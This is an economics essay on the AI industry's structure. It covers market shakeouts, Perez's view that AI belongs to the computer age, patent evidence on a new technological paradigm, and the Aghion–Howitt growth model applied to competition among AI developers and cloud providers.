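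Evidence on market shares and exits is much thinner for AI applications because they range from legal software to companions and nobody counts them all. Ramp found that young AI companies were catching up with established software firms in some categories. The investment writer Azeem Azhar, in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, including purchases from application firms such as the coding company Cursor. In the 2026 journal version of their study, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues still described applications as being in their infancy outside a few industries. Most of these markets are probably in Agarwal and Gort's second stage, in which many firms enter.

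Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters, left two parts of the industry at different times. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021 and trained their own models. In 2024 Google licensed its technology and rehired the founders, and Character.AI stopped building leading models. Its interim chief executive told the Financial Times that building them had become too expensive for a start-up. This exit from model building fits Klepper's theory well.

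The bankruptcy in October 2026 fits less well. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) connects it with lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Large rivals with lower costs may have added to the company's troubles, but one failure after such lawsuits doesn't show that a shakeout of applications has begun. The service may also continue under a new owner, since a bidder offered over $32 million for it at auction in December, subject to court approval.

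### Entrepreneurial, routinized or both?

General models have mixed results on the measures that Breschi and his co-authors applied to patents. Concentration is high, with the ten largest versions taking 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in the median week, and few newcomers build closed models. Both are signs of the routinized regime, in which large established firms do most of the innovating. The ranking is also unstable, which is a sign of the entrepreneurial regime. But the lead has mostly passed between companies that could already afford to compete, so general models look closer to a routinized regime with unusually strong competition at the top. Chips and large clouds fit the routinized regime more clearly.

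AI applications and the hosting of open models look entrepreneurial, since entry is cheap and there are many newcomers. In a master's thesis, *Artificial Intelligence as a Hybrid Schumpeterian Technological Regime*, Montagna (2026) reaches a similar view of AI as a whole, using 19,459 patents filed between 2006 and 2024. More than 7,000 applicants filed them, but a small group of leaders held a disproportionate share. Patents don't cover many AI applications, but his division between a concentrated core and an open edge agrees with the market data.

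This division may not last. Jovanovic and Tse find that shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves quickly, and few technologies have improved as quickly as language models. The number of American carmakers peaked about fourteen years after the industry's first sales. General models have been on sale for only six years, so it is too early to assume that the many developers of open models will last. They could survive if they serve uses that don't require the newest model, or if governments and large companies fund them for reasons other than sales.

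AI applications could stay open to new firms for longer if they resemble the early laser industry, with legal, medical and design software each needing its own knowledge and customers. That could change if one general product became good enough to replace many specialised ones. Model developers already sell coding agents that compete with the products of companies that buy their models. If the same agent could also draft contracts and keep accounts, a large developer could spread its research costs over all of these markets, and Klepper's advantage of size would affect firms it had not affected before.

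## Is AI the start of a new technological era or a stage of the computer age?

AI agents that can write software, draft contracts and keep accounts affect many industries beyond software, as electricity and the computer did. Historians name whole periods after those two technologies. AI may be starting a new period, or it may be the latest stage of the computer age. If it is starting a new one, companies, schools and laws may need decades to adjust. If it is part of the computer age, much of what it needs is already in place.

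### Paradigms, trajectories and revolutions

Dosi's concept of technological paradigms helps explain why engineers in a field tend to work on the same problems in the same way. He defined a paradigm as "a pattern of solution of selected technological problems" that rests on particular scientific principles and materials. In computer chips, the problem is how to fit more and faster switches on a piece of silicon, and the principles come from semiconductor physics. Normal progress within a paradigm is called a technological trajectory. Chip makers followed one for decades as they made transistors smaller, with each generation of chips building on the last. The earlier switch from vacuum tubes to transistors was a change of paradigm, because knowing how to make a better tube helped little in making a transistor.

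By this definition, AI is a partial break. As Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, older AI programs followed explicit rules and formal logic, while today's systems find patterns in data. But neural networks still run on silicon chips, and their developers still write ordinary computer code.

In the 1980s, Freeman and the economist Carlota Perez extended the idea from single fields to the whole economy. Their "techno-economic paradigm" is a cluster of related technologies with the infrastructure, forms of organisation and institutions that suit it. Mass-produced cars, for example, went with cheap oil, good roads and large factories run in a new way. Institutions usually change more slowly than technology, and Freeman and Perez thought this "mismatch" could delay the productivity gains from new technology.

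Perez calls the arrival of such a cluster a technological revolution. It generally includes a cheap input that almost every industry can use, such as oil, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster and cheaper. She counts five:

- the industrial revolution, from the 1770s
- steam and railways, from the 1830s
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from the 1870s
- oil, cars and mass production, from the 1910s
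- computing and communications, from the 1970s

### Perez's case for the computer age

Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI is a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution. AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors, and all of them mechanise mental work. She thinks AI may be the third leap of the information revolution, after the microprocessor and the internet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recalls that she gave him a similar answer when he asked whether AI was the sixth revolution.

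Perez's closest parallel to AI is plastics. In the 1930s nylon, polystyrene and synthetic rubber began to enter almost every industry. They made some skills worthless and ruined several countries that exported natural materials. Yet they belonged to the age of oil and mass production, which had begun two decades earlier. Electricity had even wider effects, but Perez places it in the age of steel because electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel.

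Perez argues that electricity, a standard example of a general-purpose technology, did not start its own era. If she is right, AI could also be a general-purpose technology without starting one. Many writers on AI treat whether it is a general-purpose technology and whether it starts a new era as the same question.

In her account, AI could also become more important later. Cheap steel improved the railways in the 1860s before it became central to the next revolution, and large computers existed for two decades before the microprocessor. AI might similarly lead to a sixth revolution that combines it with biotechnology and new materials. This makes her view difficult to refute, because she can call AI a stage of the information revolution if it mostly improves digital industries, and a forerunner of the next revolution if it transforms everything else as well.

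### Testing the idea with patents

Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) tried to settle the matter with data in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* They argue that a new paradigm should differ from progress along an old trajectory in several ways:

- **Departure:** inventors move away from the old knowledge base.
- **Spread:** the technology reaches many industries.
- **New leaders:** young firms overtake established ones.
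- **Follow-on innovation:** the technology leads to further inventions.

They searched patents worldwide for 50 terms in titles and abstracts. This gave them 101,594 AI inventions from 2000 to 2016, filed by 23,915 companies, universities and other applicants. The number of inventions rose from 2,372 in 2000 to 14,205 in 2016. These are the main changes in who filed them:

| Measure | Start of the period | End of the period |
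|---|---|---|
| Share of AI inventions from core computing and communications industries | About 50% | About 35% |
| Share from other service industries | About 12% | 36% |
| Share from the year's top 50 applicants | About 50% | Under 30% |
| First-time applicants, as a share of the year's total | About 55% (2006) | Almost 70% |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years |
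| Median staff at the first AI patent | About 150 (late 2000s) | About 80 |

Damioli and his co-authors concluded that an entrepreneurial regime had emerged in AI and that AI may be producing a new paradigm. The published version of their paper, *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. It adds that AI may instead be "a major radical transformation within the ICT [information and communications technology] paradigm", which is close to Perez's position.

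### Did AI leave the computer industry behind?

The fall from 50% to 35% is a fall in share, during a period when the total grew very fast. Makers of computers, electronics and electrical equipment filed about 35% of AI inventions in 2000–2005 and 25% in 2011–2016. The total almost quadrupled between these periods, so their own AI inventions rose about 2.7 times, while those of others grew faster.

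An applicant's industry is also a poor guide to the knowledge behind a patent. A bank that patents a neural network is outside the computer industry, but its programmers use much the same chips, languages and training as other programmers. Damioli and colleagues themselves cite a study by Igna and Venturini, who found that European companies with earlier patents in computing and communications were more likely to patent AI. This suggests that AI built on the old knowledge base.

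Citations are a more direct test. A patent is "disruptive" if later inventors cite it without citing the older work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. Cao and Cai's *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) measured this for American AI patents from 1976 to 2020. It found a decline in nearly every branch of AI over the last two decades and concluded that AI had "entered the track of consolidation". This is only weak evidence against a new paradigm, because other researchers have found similar declines in many fields of science and technology.

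The evidence for AI's spread across industries is better but has a similar weakness. Education's share of AI inventions rose from 3% to 8%, that of research and professional services from 7% to 11%, and that of trade from 3% to 6%, while the share from transport equipment makers fell from 13% to 7% and that from machinery makers from 16% to 11%. But a university that patents a way to recognise tumours counts as part of the education industry, even if the method is never used in teaching. The figures show that more kinds of organisations were inventing AI, but they don't measure whether more industries were using it.

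### Were there new leaders?

Damioli and colleagues also measured how stable the ranking of applicants was, with Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of applicants and *d* is the change in an applicant's rank from one year to the next. The coefficient *ρ* is 1 if no ranks change and about 0 if the two years' rankings are unrelated. It fell from about 0.3 to less than 0.1 for AI inventions but stayed around 0.85 for the same applicants' other inventions.

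Part of this instability comes from small numbers. The average applicant in 2016 had only 2.6 AI inventions, so one more or one fewer could move it past hundreds of others. But small numbers less easily explain why the ranking of the top 50 was also less stable in AI than in other fields, and became even less stable over time.

The declining share of the top 50 is weaker evidence, because the number of applicants in a year rose from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016. The top 50 therefore went from 6% of applicants to less than 1%, and a smaller fraction of applicants normally has a smaller share of the patents. The top 50's share of the same applicants' non-AI inventions also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

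The age of the applicants is more convincing evidence. By 2016, organisations founded since 2000 filed 55% of AI inventions but only 25% of the other inventions in the sample. However, the mix of countries could affect this result. China accounted for 37% of the AI inventions, Japan for 23% and South Korea for 17%. The United States accounted for only 11% because the company database covers American applicants poorly, including the large companies but probably missing many smaller ones. If China's share grew during the period and its applicants were younger than Japan's, the average age would fall even if young firms did no better within either country.

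### Did AI lead to other inventions?

Damioli and colleagues tested for follow-on innovation among 10,624 applicants that filed their first AI patent between 2003 and 2013. These applicants filed patents for an average of 24.4 non-AI inventions in the three years before their first AI patent and 43.6 in the three years after, an increase of 78.7%. For the whole sample, the increase over an average three-year period was 5.9%.

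The study has no comparison group of similar applicants that did not start patenting AI. Suppose an electronics company doubles its research staff. It will probably file more patents of every kind, and one of them may be its first on AI. The increase after that AI patent would then come from the larger staff. A better comparison would match each applicant that started patenting AI with one of the same size, age and recent growth that did not.

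The increase was also very uneven. The top tenth of applicants, ranked by their earlier non-AI inventions, made 79.8% of it. Damioli and his co-authors take this as a sign that AI helps mainly those with a lot of absorptive capacity. But the top tenth had also filed about 96% of the earlier inventions, so 79.8% is less than their usual share. Their results for each group work out as follows:

| Applicants, ranked by earlier non-AI inventions | Average before | Average after | Increase |
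|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest three quarters | 0.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Next 15% | 7.0 | 30.0 | 329% |
| Next 9% | 138.0 | 271.5 | 97% |
| Top 1% | 1,070.5 | 1,382.0 | 29% |

The most experienced applicants had the smallest percentage gains, apart from those with almost no earlier patents. Some of this is a statistical effect, since an applicant that happened to have three quiet years would be placed in a low group and then recover. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that AI helps large, experienced inventors the most.

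*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use generative AI experimented more with software libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programmers build on. They tried libraries that were new to them and combinations that nobody had used before. Damioli and his co-authors studied organisations that invent AI, whereas these innovations come from its users, as the idea of a general-purpose technology requires. But programming is central to the computer age, so these findings provide little evidence about whether AI is a departure from it.

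### What later patents show

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) extend the record to 2023 in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents from their text because earlier methods made many mistakes. In their comparison, fewer than half of the patents labelled as AI in the US patent office's dataset were AI patents, and the dataset missed more than 60% of actual AI patents. They did not check the keyword search that Damioli and his co-authors used, but it probably made mistakes too. Like the search behind the study of European start-ups, it included the word "robot", so a patent on a simple factory arm could count as AI.

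AI's share of all US patents rose from 15% in 2014 to 21% in 2023, and in China it rose from 3% to over 20%. This looks like a technology that spreads widely. However, the largest category in both countries was "planning", and a definition that counted 15% of US patents as AI in 2014 probably includes a lot of fairly ordinary software. AI patenting also grew at very different rates across technological fields, according to *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026).

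The American data suggest the opposite of the global study on whether AI has produced new leaders. IBM and Microsoft were among the top applicants in every branch of AI. The top 1% of applicants held a growing share of US AI patents from the early 1990s until the mid-2010s, when it peaked at just over 50%, while concentration in other fields stayed fairly stable. The top ten's share slipped after about 2016. But the number of applicants was growing, so the top 1% included more firms, and patents could spread among these leaders while they remained dominant as a group. In China, universities and state-owned companies ranked among the leaders alongside Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

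Fang and colleagues also found that share prices in both countries reacted more strongly to AI patents than to other patents, so investors expect them to be worth something. But patents are a poor guide to who sells AI. IBM leads in patents, while the leading sellers of general models include much younger companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Patent offices typically take about two years to grant a patent, so even data up to 2023 mostly describe inventions from before ChatGPT. Nobody has yet repeated the full set of tests for the generative AI period.

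### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

According to most recent assessments, AI is a general-purpose technology or soon will be. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in the OECD paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, find early signs of wide use, continuous improvement and follow-on innovation. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, though they call the evidence suggestive. Syverson (2026) describes AI as "plausibly the newest general purpose technology".

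Vannuccini and Prytkova disagreed in 2021, partly because of Clifford Bekar and colleagues' distinction between having many uses and being widely used. A technology can have a use in every industry and still matter little in most of them. In 2017, only 2.8% of American firms used or were testing machine learning. In 2019, AI jobs made up 2.4% of job advertisements in the information industry and 0.1% in construction.

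Those numbers are now badly out of date. By late 2026 a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The surveys asked different questions, but that can't explain such a large increase. The distinction is still useful, because the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms, and a firm counts as a user even if its staff only use a chatbot to write emails.

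Bekar and colleagues also required that a general-purpose technology have no close substitutes. In 2021, Vannuccini and Prytkova could reasonably say that most firms would manage without AI by returning to older software or human staff. This is probably still true of many firms, but less so as they reorganise around AI. The requirement is also demanding, since factories could have gone back to steam for some years after installing electric motors.

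Vannuccini and Prytkova's main objection is that AI is not a single technology. It combines algorithms, computing power and data, and different users need different improvements. Makers of self-driving cars want accurate algorithms and low-power chips, while hospitals want explainable algorithms and access to private medical records. Progress in one part often has to wait for progress in another. They therefore prefer to call AI a "large technical system", like a telephone network. In the later journal version, *Artificial Intelligence's new clothes?* (2024), they warn that the AI industry is already becoming rigid, with its imbalances of power built in.

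This describes well how AI develops, but it doesn't rule out the other label. The historian Thomas Hughes developed the idea of large technical systems from the history of electric power, so one technology can have both labels. The choice of label matters more for policy. Someone who sees AI as a single technology may only ask whether firms adopt it, while someone who sees it as a system will also ask who controls the chips and the data.

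Bresnahan, who helped to name general-purpose technologies, is more concerned with where firms use AI. He writes in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) that AI already earned hundreds of billions of dollars in two kinds of applications, matching consumers with products and running user interfaces. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (Bresnahan, 2024; GPT here means general-purpose technology), he notes that these early successes did not require digital transformation, the reorganisation of a business around digital technology. An online shop can replace its recommendation algorithm with a better one overnight, but a hospital that wants AI to plan treatments may first have to connect its records and change how doctors and nurses work together. He expects wider use of AI to require such changes and further innovations.

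Generative AI has made the need to reorganise less of an obstacle, since an employee can ask a chatbot for help without changing how the firm is organised. But the pattern Bresnahan described has not disappeared. Programming made up about half of the classified use on OpenRouter, and programmers already did all of their work on computers. AI now looks like a general-purpose technology, though the evidence for deep use is much weaker than the evidence for wide use.

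### Can anyone tell before it is over?

Some economists doubt that such labels mean much until decades later. In the 1980s Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak criticised the theory of long waves, which holds that major innovations cause cycles of boom and slump lasting about half a century. They wanted its supporters to show that innovation causes the waves and to explain its timing, how its effects spread through the whole economy, and why the pattern repeats. Perez's five revolutions began roughly 60, 40, 40 and 60 years apart. Five cases are too few to establish a regular cycle, and historians have some freedom to choose the dates in hindsight.

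In a related objection, Alexander Field argued that economic history can do without the concept of general-purpose technologies, because its criteria are loose and researchers disagree about what qualifies. Past predictions support him. Vannuccini and Prytkova list earlier candidates that include recombinant DNA, carbon nanotubes and 3D printing. All of them have uses, but few people would now consider carbon nanotubes as important as steam power.

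One approach is to set the criteria in advance and apply them to several technologies. Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis did this with online job advertisements, comparing machine learning with other emerging technologies. Damioli and colleagues cite their work as early support for AI as a general-purpose technology. This approach is better than choosing a label afterwards because it could show that AI does not meet the criteria.

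The patent study only partly meets this standard. Its tests could have failed, for instance if AI had stayed with old electronics companies. But it compares AI only with the same applicants' other patents, not with another young technology such as smartphones or solar cells. Newcomers, young firms and unstable rankings are common in the early years of an industry, whether or not it belongs to a new paradigm, so the results may show only that AI was young.

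For now, the evidence better fits Perez's view that AI belongs to the computer age. The largest AI companies mostly sell software and computing over the internet to customers who already own computers. Their data centres are partly new infrastructure, but they reach those customers through existing networks. Large new industries in medicine or materials would be a much stronger sign of a new era if they had their own factories and suppliers and made products that people could not have developed without AI.

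## How does creative destruction produce growth, and how does AI change the incentives?

AI developers spend billions of dollars on models that rivals often surpass within months. Firms will keep paying for this research only if they expect a profit. In Aghion and Howitt's growth model, the prospect of profit leads firms to do research, and one firm's successful research ends another firm's profit.

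### The Aghion–Howitt model

Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, give a simplified version of the 1992 model. Every worker either does research or makes an intermediate good, such as a machine part, which other firms turn into final products. The firm with the best version of the part is its only seller. Better versions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ*n* a year, where *n* is the number of researchers and λ measures how productive each of them is. Each new version multiplies productivity by γ and drives the old seller out of the market. Average growth is then

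*g* = λ*n* × ln γ

where ln is the natural logarithm. With one innovation every ten years on average, λ*n* is 0.1. If each innovation raises productivity by 20%, γ is 1.2 and growth is 0.1 × 0.182, or about 1.8% a year. Twice as many innovations would double growth to about 3.6%.

The value of an innovation depends on how long its owner can expect to keep the market:

*V* = π / (*r* + λ*n*)

Here π is the yearly profit and *r* the interest rate. At 5% interest, a monopoly that lasted forever would be worth 1 / 0.05, or 20 years' profit. If rivals replace the owner at a rate of 10% a year, the monopoly is worth 1 / (0.05 + 0.10), or 6.7 years' profit. Doubling the rate of innovation cuts this to 4 years' profit. Faster growth makes each innovation less valuable to the firm that owns it.

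People move into research until it pays no better than ordinary work:

wage = λ × *V* of the next innovation

Suppose there are 100 workers, λ is 0.006, and the seller's profit equals a quarter of its wage bill. In the model, about 17 of them then work in research and 83 in production, which gives the innovation rate of 0.1. The next innovation will raise wages by 20%, so its owner will earn 0.25 × 1.2 × 83.3, or 25 times today's yearly wage, each year. The innovation is therefore worth 25 / 0.15, or 167 times today's yearly wage. A researcher has a 0.6% chance of making the innovation in a given year, so the expected gain from a year of research is 0.006 × 167, or one yearly wage, the same as the pay in production.

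Research expands when investors are more patient, the market is larger, innovations are bigger or researchers are more productive. If a tool such as AI doubled researchers' productivity (λ), the number of researchers in the example would rise only from 17 to 20, but innovations would arrive 2.4 times as often, and each would be worth only 3.5 years' profit.

Newcomers do all the research in this model. An outsider who makes the next innovation gains a business worth 167 yearly wages. The current seller already owns a business worth 139, so the same innovation would add only 28, which is too little to pay for the research. Kenneth Arrow pointed out this weak incentive in 1962.

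### Too little research or too much

The profit from an innovation can be smaller or larger than its benefit to society. Suppose an innovation benefits society by €10 million a year forever, which is worth €200 million today at 5% interest. Even if the innovator collected all of that benefit until a rival took over, it could expect only 6.7 years' worth, or €67 million. If the research cost €100 million, nobody would fund it, although society would gain from it. Later innovators also build on the idea without paying for it, which is called a knowledge spillover.

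The opposite can happen when an innovation mainly takes customers from someone else. A firm might spend €40 million on a slightly better product and take over a business worth €67 million, while the improvement itself is worth only €10 million. The firm would gain €27 million, but society would lose €30 million. Economists call this business stealing. A new AI model could have the same effect if it were just good enough to win over most programmers but hardly helped them work better.

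Aghion and Howitt showed that either effect can be larger, so an unregulated market may grow too slowly or too fast. The model therefore doesn't always justify research subsidies. Business stealing matters most when innovations are small, because even a small improvement can win the whole market.

### Competition between close rivals

In the 1992 model, tougher competition between sellers can only reduce research, because it lowers the profit innovators hope for. But studies of British firms in the 1990s found more innovation and growth where competition was stronger. In *The Creative Destruction Approach to Growth Economics*, Aghion and Howitt (2023) describe tracing this conflict to the model's assumption that only outsiders innovate. Real firms often have profits to lose before they innovate, unlike the outsiders in the model.

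The revised model has two firms in each industry. They are either level or one step apart, and the one behind must catch up before it can lead. Suppose a leader earns €100 million and a laggard earns nothing. Two level firms that collude earn €50 million each, so either would gain €50 million by pulling ahead. If they compete so hard that each earns only €10 million, pulling ahead is worth €90 million. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to do research to escape it. But it also means that a laggard that catches up gains only €10 million at first, instead of €50 million, which discourages it unless it is patient enough to count on leading later.

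Aghion and Howitt compare this to a very good student joining a class. The best students work harder to stay on top, and the weakest give up.

An industry moves back and forth between the two states, so the slower step holds up the whole process. The yearly rates in this table are invented, and the last two columns follow from the model:

| Competition | Rate at which one of two level firms pulls ahead | Rate at which a laggard catches up | Industries with a gap | Innovations per industry per year |
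|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Strong | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.15 |

Innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, a pattern economists call an inverted U. When competition is weak, most industries have two firms with similar technology and little pressure to improve it, so more competition leads them to innovate more. Most industries have a discouraged laggard once competition is strong, and more competition then reduces innovation.

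The revised model also changes the role of patents. Competition lowers the profit of a firm level with its rivals if it doesn't innovate, and a patent raises its profit if it does, so both increase the gain from innovating. Aghion, Howitt and Susanne Prantl found support for this in the European single market, which increased innovation in countries with strong patent rights but not in those with weaker ones.

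### How good is the evidence for the inverted U?

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the model using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 British listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those often cited by later patents, and competition by how low the average profit margin was. They had 354 observations, each for one industry in one year.

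Innovation peaked at a profit margin of about 5%, close to the median. The study's preferred estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin produced about 36% less innovation than one at the peak, and an industry with a 1% margin about 31% less. Innovation can also affect competition, for example when a successful product drives rivals out. The curve hardly changed when the study accounted for this by using changes in competition that came from Margaret Thatcher's privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the British competition authority.

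Later work gives less support to the inverted U. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, studied American manufacturing firms, using exchange rates as an outside source of changes in competition, and found a mildly negative relationship instead of an inverted U. FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, a record of attempts to reproduce the original inverted-U study, lists a 2011 paper by Correa that found the inverted U did not hold.

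After Aghion and Howitt won the Nobel prize, the statistician Andrew Gelman reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025). He found a probability of more than 99% that the curve is an inverted U, but only by assuming, as the original study did, that it has the same shape in every industry. He also doubted whether profit margins and patents are good measures of competition and innovation.

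A study of more than 5,000 British business lines from 1987 to 1993 also found a difference between leaders and laggards. The entry of advanced foreign firms raised productivity growth among incumbents near the technological frontier and lowered it among those far behind. Aghion and Howitt worked on this study too, so it is not an independent test. The inverted U is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to determine how much competition an AI market should have.

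### Winners who block their successors

In his Nobel lecture of 8 December 2025, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) put a contradiction at the centre of the theory. Innovators need the prospect of monopoly profits, but they can later use those profits to keep the next innovators out. He described regulating a market economy as largely a matter of managing this conflict.

In the earlier example, a firm that halved the rate at which rivals replace it, from 10% to 5% a year, would raise the value of its position from 6.7 to 10 years' profit. It would therefore be worth spending up to 3.3 years' profit on lobbying, lawsuits or buying rivals to achieve this. Growth would fall from 1.8% to 0.9%.

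Aghion and Howitt's favourite case is South Korea, where large family-controlled conglomerates (chaebols) grew rich by catching up with foreign technology. The two economists say the chaebols then used their wealth to press politicians and judges not to strengthen competition rules. The financial crisis of 1997–98 bankrupted some chaebols, including Daewoo, and weakened others. Afterwards, more firms from outside the chaebols entered the market, and patenting and productivity growth increased.

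Schumpeter expected large incumbents to eventually stifle innovation for good. Aghion and Howitt are more hopeful because they think competition policy can prevent this. Others read their 1992 model as a reason for caution about such policy. In a dispute that The Sling covered, the economist Brian Albrecht argued that the number of firms at any one time matters less than whether innovators can challenge incumbents. The model supports him on this point, since its product always has a single seller and the economy still grows. But it doesn't justify tolerating a seller who blocks challengers, and Aghion himself calls for vigorous competition policy.

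### The precedent from information technology

Large firms can also discourage innovation without deliberately blocking anyone. American productivity grew by 0.79% a year from 1988 to 1995, 2.11% from 1996 to 2005, and 0.37% from 2006 to 2019. Over the same period, large firms gained market share in many industries. *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2022) offers one explanation for both trends.

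In their model, some firms are permanently more efficient than others. Walmart and Amazon, for example, have logistics that rivals find hard to copy. Managing many products is expensive, which limits how far these firms can expand. When information technology lowers that cost, they move into more product lines, and productivity rises quickly for some years.

Later, an innovator in any product line is more likely to face an efficient rival. Suppose each innovation improves quality by 20% and efficient firms have a 10% productivity advantage. An ordinary firm with a new product can charge 20% more than its costs if its closest rival is another ordinary firm, and it keeps 16.7% of sales as profit. Against an efficient rival, it can charge only 9% more than its costs and keeps 8.3%. This halves its expected profit, so it does less research, and growth falls below its original rate.

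The economists then chose values that matched American data. Lower management costs explained 0.25 points of the 0.42-point fall in growth between the first and last periods. They explained only 0.31 points of the 1.31-point acceleration in between, so something else must have caused most of the boom. In a second version, the advantage of large firms grew instead, which reduced long-run growth by 0.63 points. This was more than the actual fall, so the model fit the data only if research became cheaper.

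The Banque de France's edition of *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* adds that industries that used information technology heavily had both the boom and the later decline. The theory predicts this, but there are other explanations. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that laggards found it harder to learn from leaders, partly because leaders acquired patents defensively. Other economists blame falling interest rates or slower population growth. The theory is one possible account, and its good fit to the chosen targets doesn't rule out the others.

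### What AI does to these incentives

Replacement is far faster in language models than in any of these examples. Zhang and colleagues estimated a yearly loss rate of 2.78 for leading model versions. At that rate, with 5% interest and no market growth, a version would be worth 1 / (2.78 + 0.05) years' profit, or about four months' profit.

Developers can accept this while the market grows quickly. They also keep what they need to build their next AI model, whereas incumbents in the 1992 economic model never innovate again. The revised model, in which evenly matched firms must keep improving to escape their rivals, therefore fits developers better.

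The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes this competition with data up to April 2026. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and most held such a position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

But fast replacement also makes it more attractive to hold on to customers by other means. Halving a loss rate of 10% a year makes a position 50% more valuable, while halving a rate of 2.78 a year nearly doubles its value. AI developers therefore have strong reasons both to improve their models and to make switching harder, and these reasons will matter more if market growth slows.

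In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, Aghion warns that unless policy changes, he expects AI to follow information technology in producing a burst of growth and then stagnation, because a few companies already dominate cloud computing and specialised chips. Caixin's *Tech Monopolies Could Blunt AI's Economic Gains, Warns Nobel Laureate Aghion* (2026) reports a similar warning from September 2026 and his estimate that AI could add more than one percentage point to yearly productivity growth.

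Aghion's proposals include access to training data, support for open-source models, and an extension of the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, to the whole AI supply chain. In Partridge's interview, *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion reveals the key to GDP growth*, he suggested that governments should force firms to share data and break up those that refuse. He also wants regulators to judge a merger by its effect on future innovation as well as on market share. But he warned that too many rules would help incumbents, because they handle regulators better than new firms do.

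The theory of falling growth doesn't support all of this. Its firms expand through research and never buy one another, so it offers no evidence about mergers. It also assumes a fixed set of firms, while Aghion's warning is largely about newcomers. The theory applies more directly to firms that use AI. In a column on interest.co.nz, Aghion and his co-authors noted that firms that adopt AI are mostly larger and more productive than those that don't. If AI widens that lead, smaller innovators will face stronger rivals in many industries, even if the market for AI models stays competitive.

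Europe has a different problem, according to Aghion. New firms keep arriving in the United States, but "in Europe, you have the same incumbents," he said in a lecture that LSE's *Creative destruction, AI, and the European recovery* (2026) summarises. He attributes this to an incomplete single market, fragmented rules and a low tolerance of failure. Limits on American cloud companies would not remove these obstacles. Europe also lacks computing power, Aghion told the newspaper Ara in June 2026 (*Philippe Aghion*, 2026), though he thought it could still compete because Chinese developers had made a cheaper equivalent of ChatGPT. That example also suggests that the leading AI firms' position is less secure than his warnings imply.

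### Acquisitions, partnerships and computing power

*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), another OECD paper, found that large incumbents frequently buy AI start-ups, and that firms with AI patents raised their prices faster relative to costs, especially in information technology. Firms that adopted older, non-generative AI showed no significant increase in market power. These findings are correlations. A firm can also charge more because its product is better, and innovators need that reward in the Aghion–Howitt model.

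Investors are more willing to fund a start-up if they expect a large company to buy it, but once the sale is complete, the start-up can no longer displace the buyer. A large company can also get much of the same benefit without buying the start-up, as Google did with Character.AI and Nvidia with Groq. A merger rule that applies only to changes of ownership might miss such deals.

Partnerships with cloud companies give AI developers the money and computing power to challenge Google or Microsoft, but the cloud company may be a supplier, investor and competitor at once. The OECD warns that such cloud companies could favour their own AI services, bundle AI with products customers already use, or give only selected firms access to the most capable models. Exclusive data contracts could also keep new developers from training competitive models. Few newcomers could avoid depending on these companies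 by building their own data centres, given how much the largest cloud companies invest.

*A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, is more optimistic. It argues that intense competition may last, partly because of open models, and recommends action only at particular chokepoints. One is a customer's history with an AI service. Someone whose assistant has learned from two years of emails and projects may stay with it even when a rival has a better model, unless they can transfer that history.

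So far, these barriers have not stopped rapid improvement in language models. This is consistent with Aghion's theory, which also predicts a boom before the slowdown. Better evidence for the theory would be a lasting fall in the number of frontier developers, together with rising profit margins and slower improvement. Entry among developers of closed models stalled in 2025, but improvement has not slowed.

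### Fixed industries and known odds

Evolutionary economists have a more basic objection, that no new industry ever appears in any of these models. The models can therefore describe how one AI developer replaces another, but not how the AI industry began. A chatbot would have to count as a better version of something people already bought.

The other objection is that firms in the models know the odds of success. Nobody could have worked out those odds for the transformer in 2017, when it was a method for translation. Aghion and Howitt's supporters could reply that the average over thousands of projects may be predictable even if no single project is, just as an insurer can predict the number of fires but not which house will burn. That reply works for an established industry such as medicines, where firms have long records of success and failure, but a new industry has no such record.

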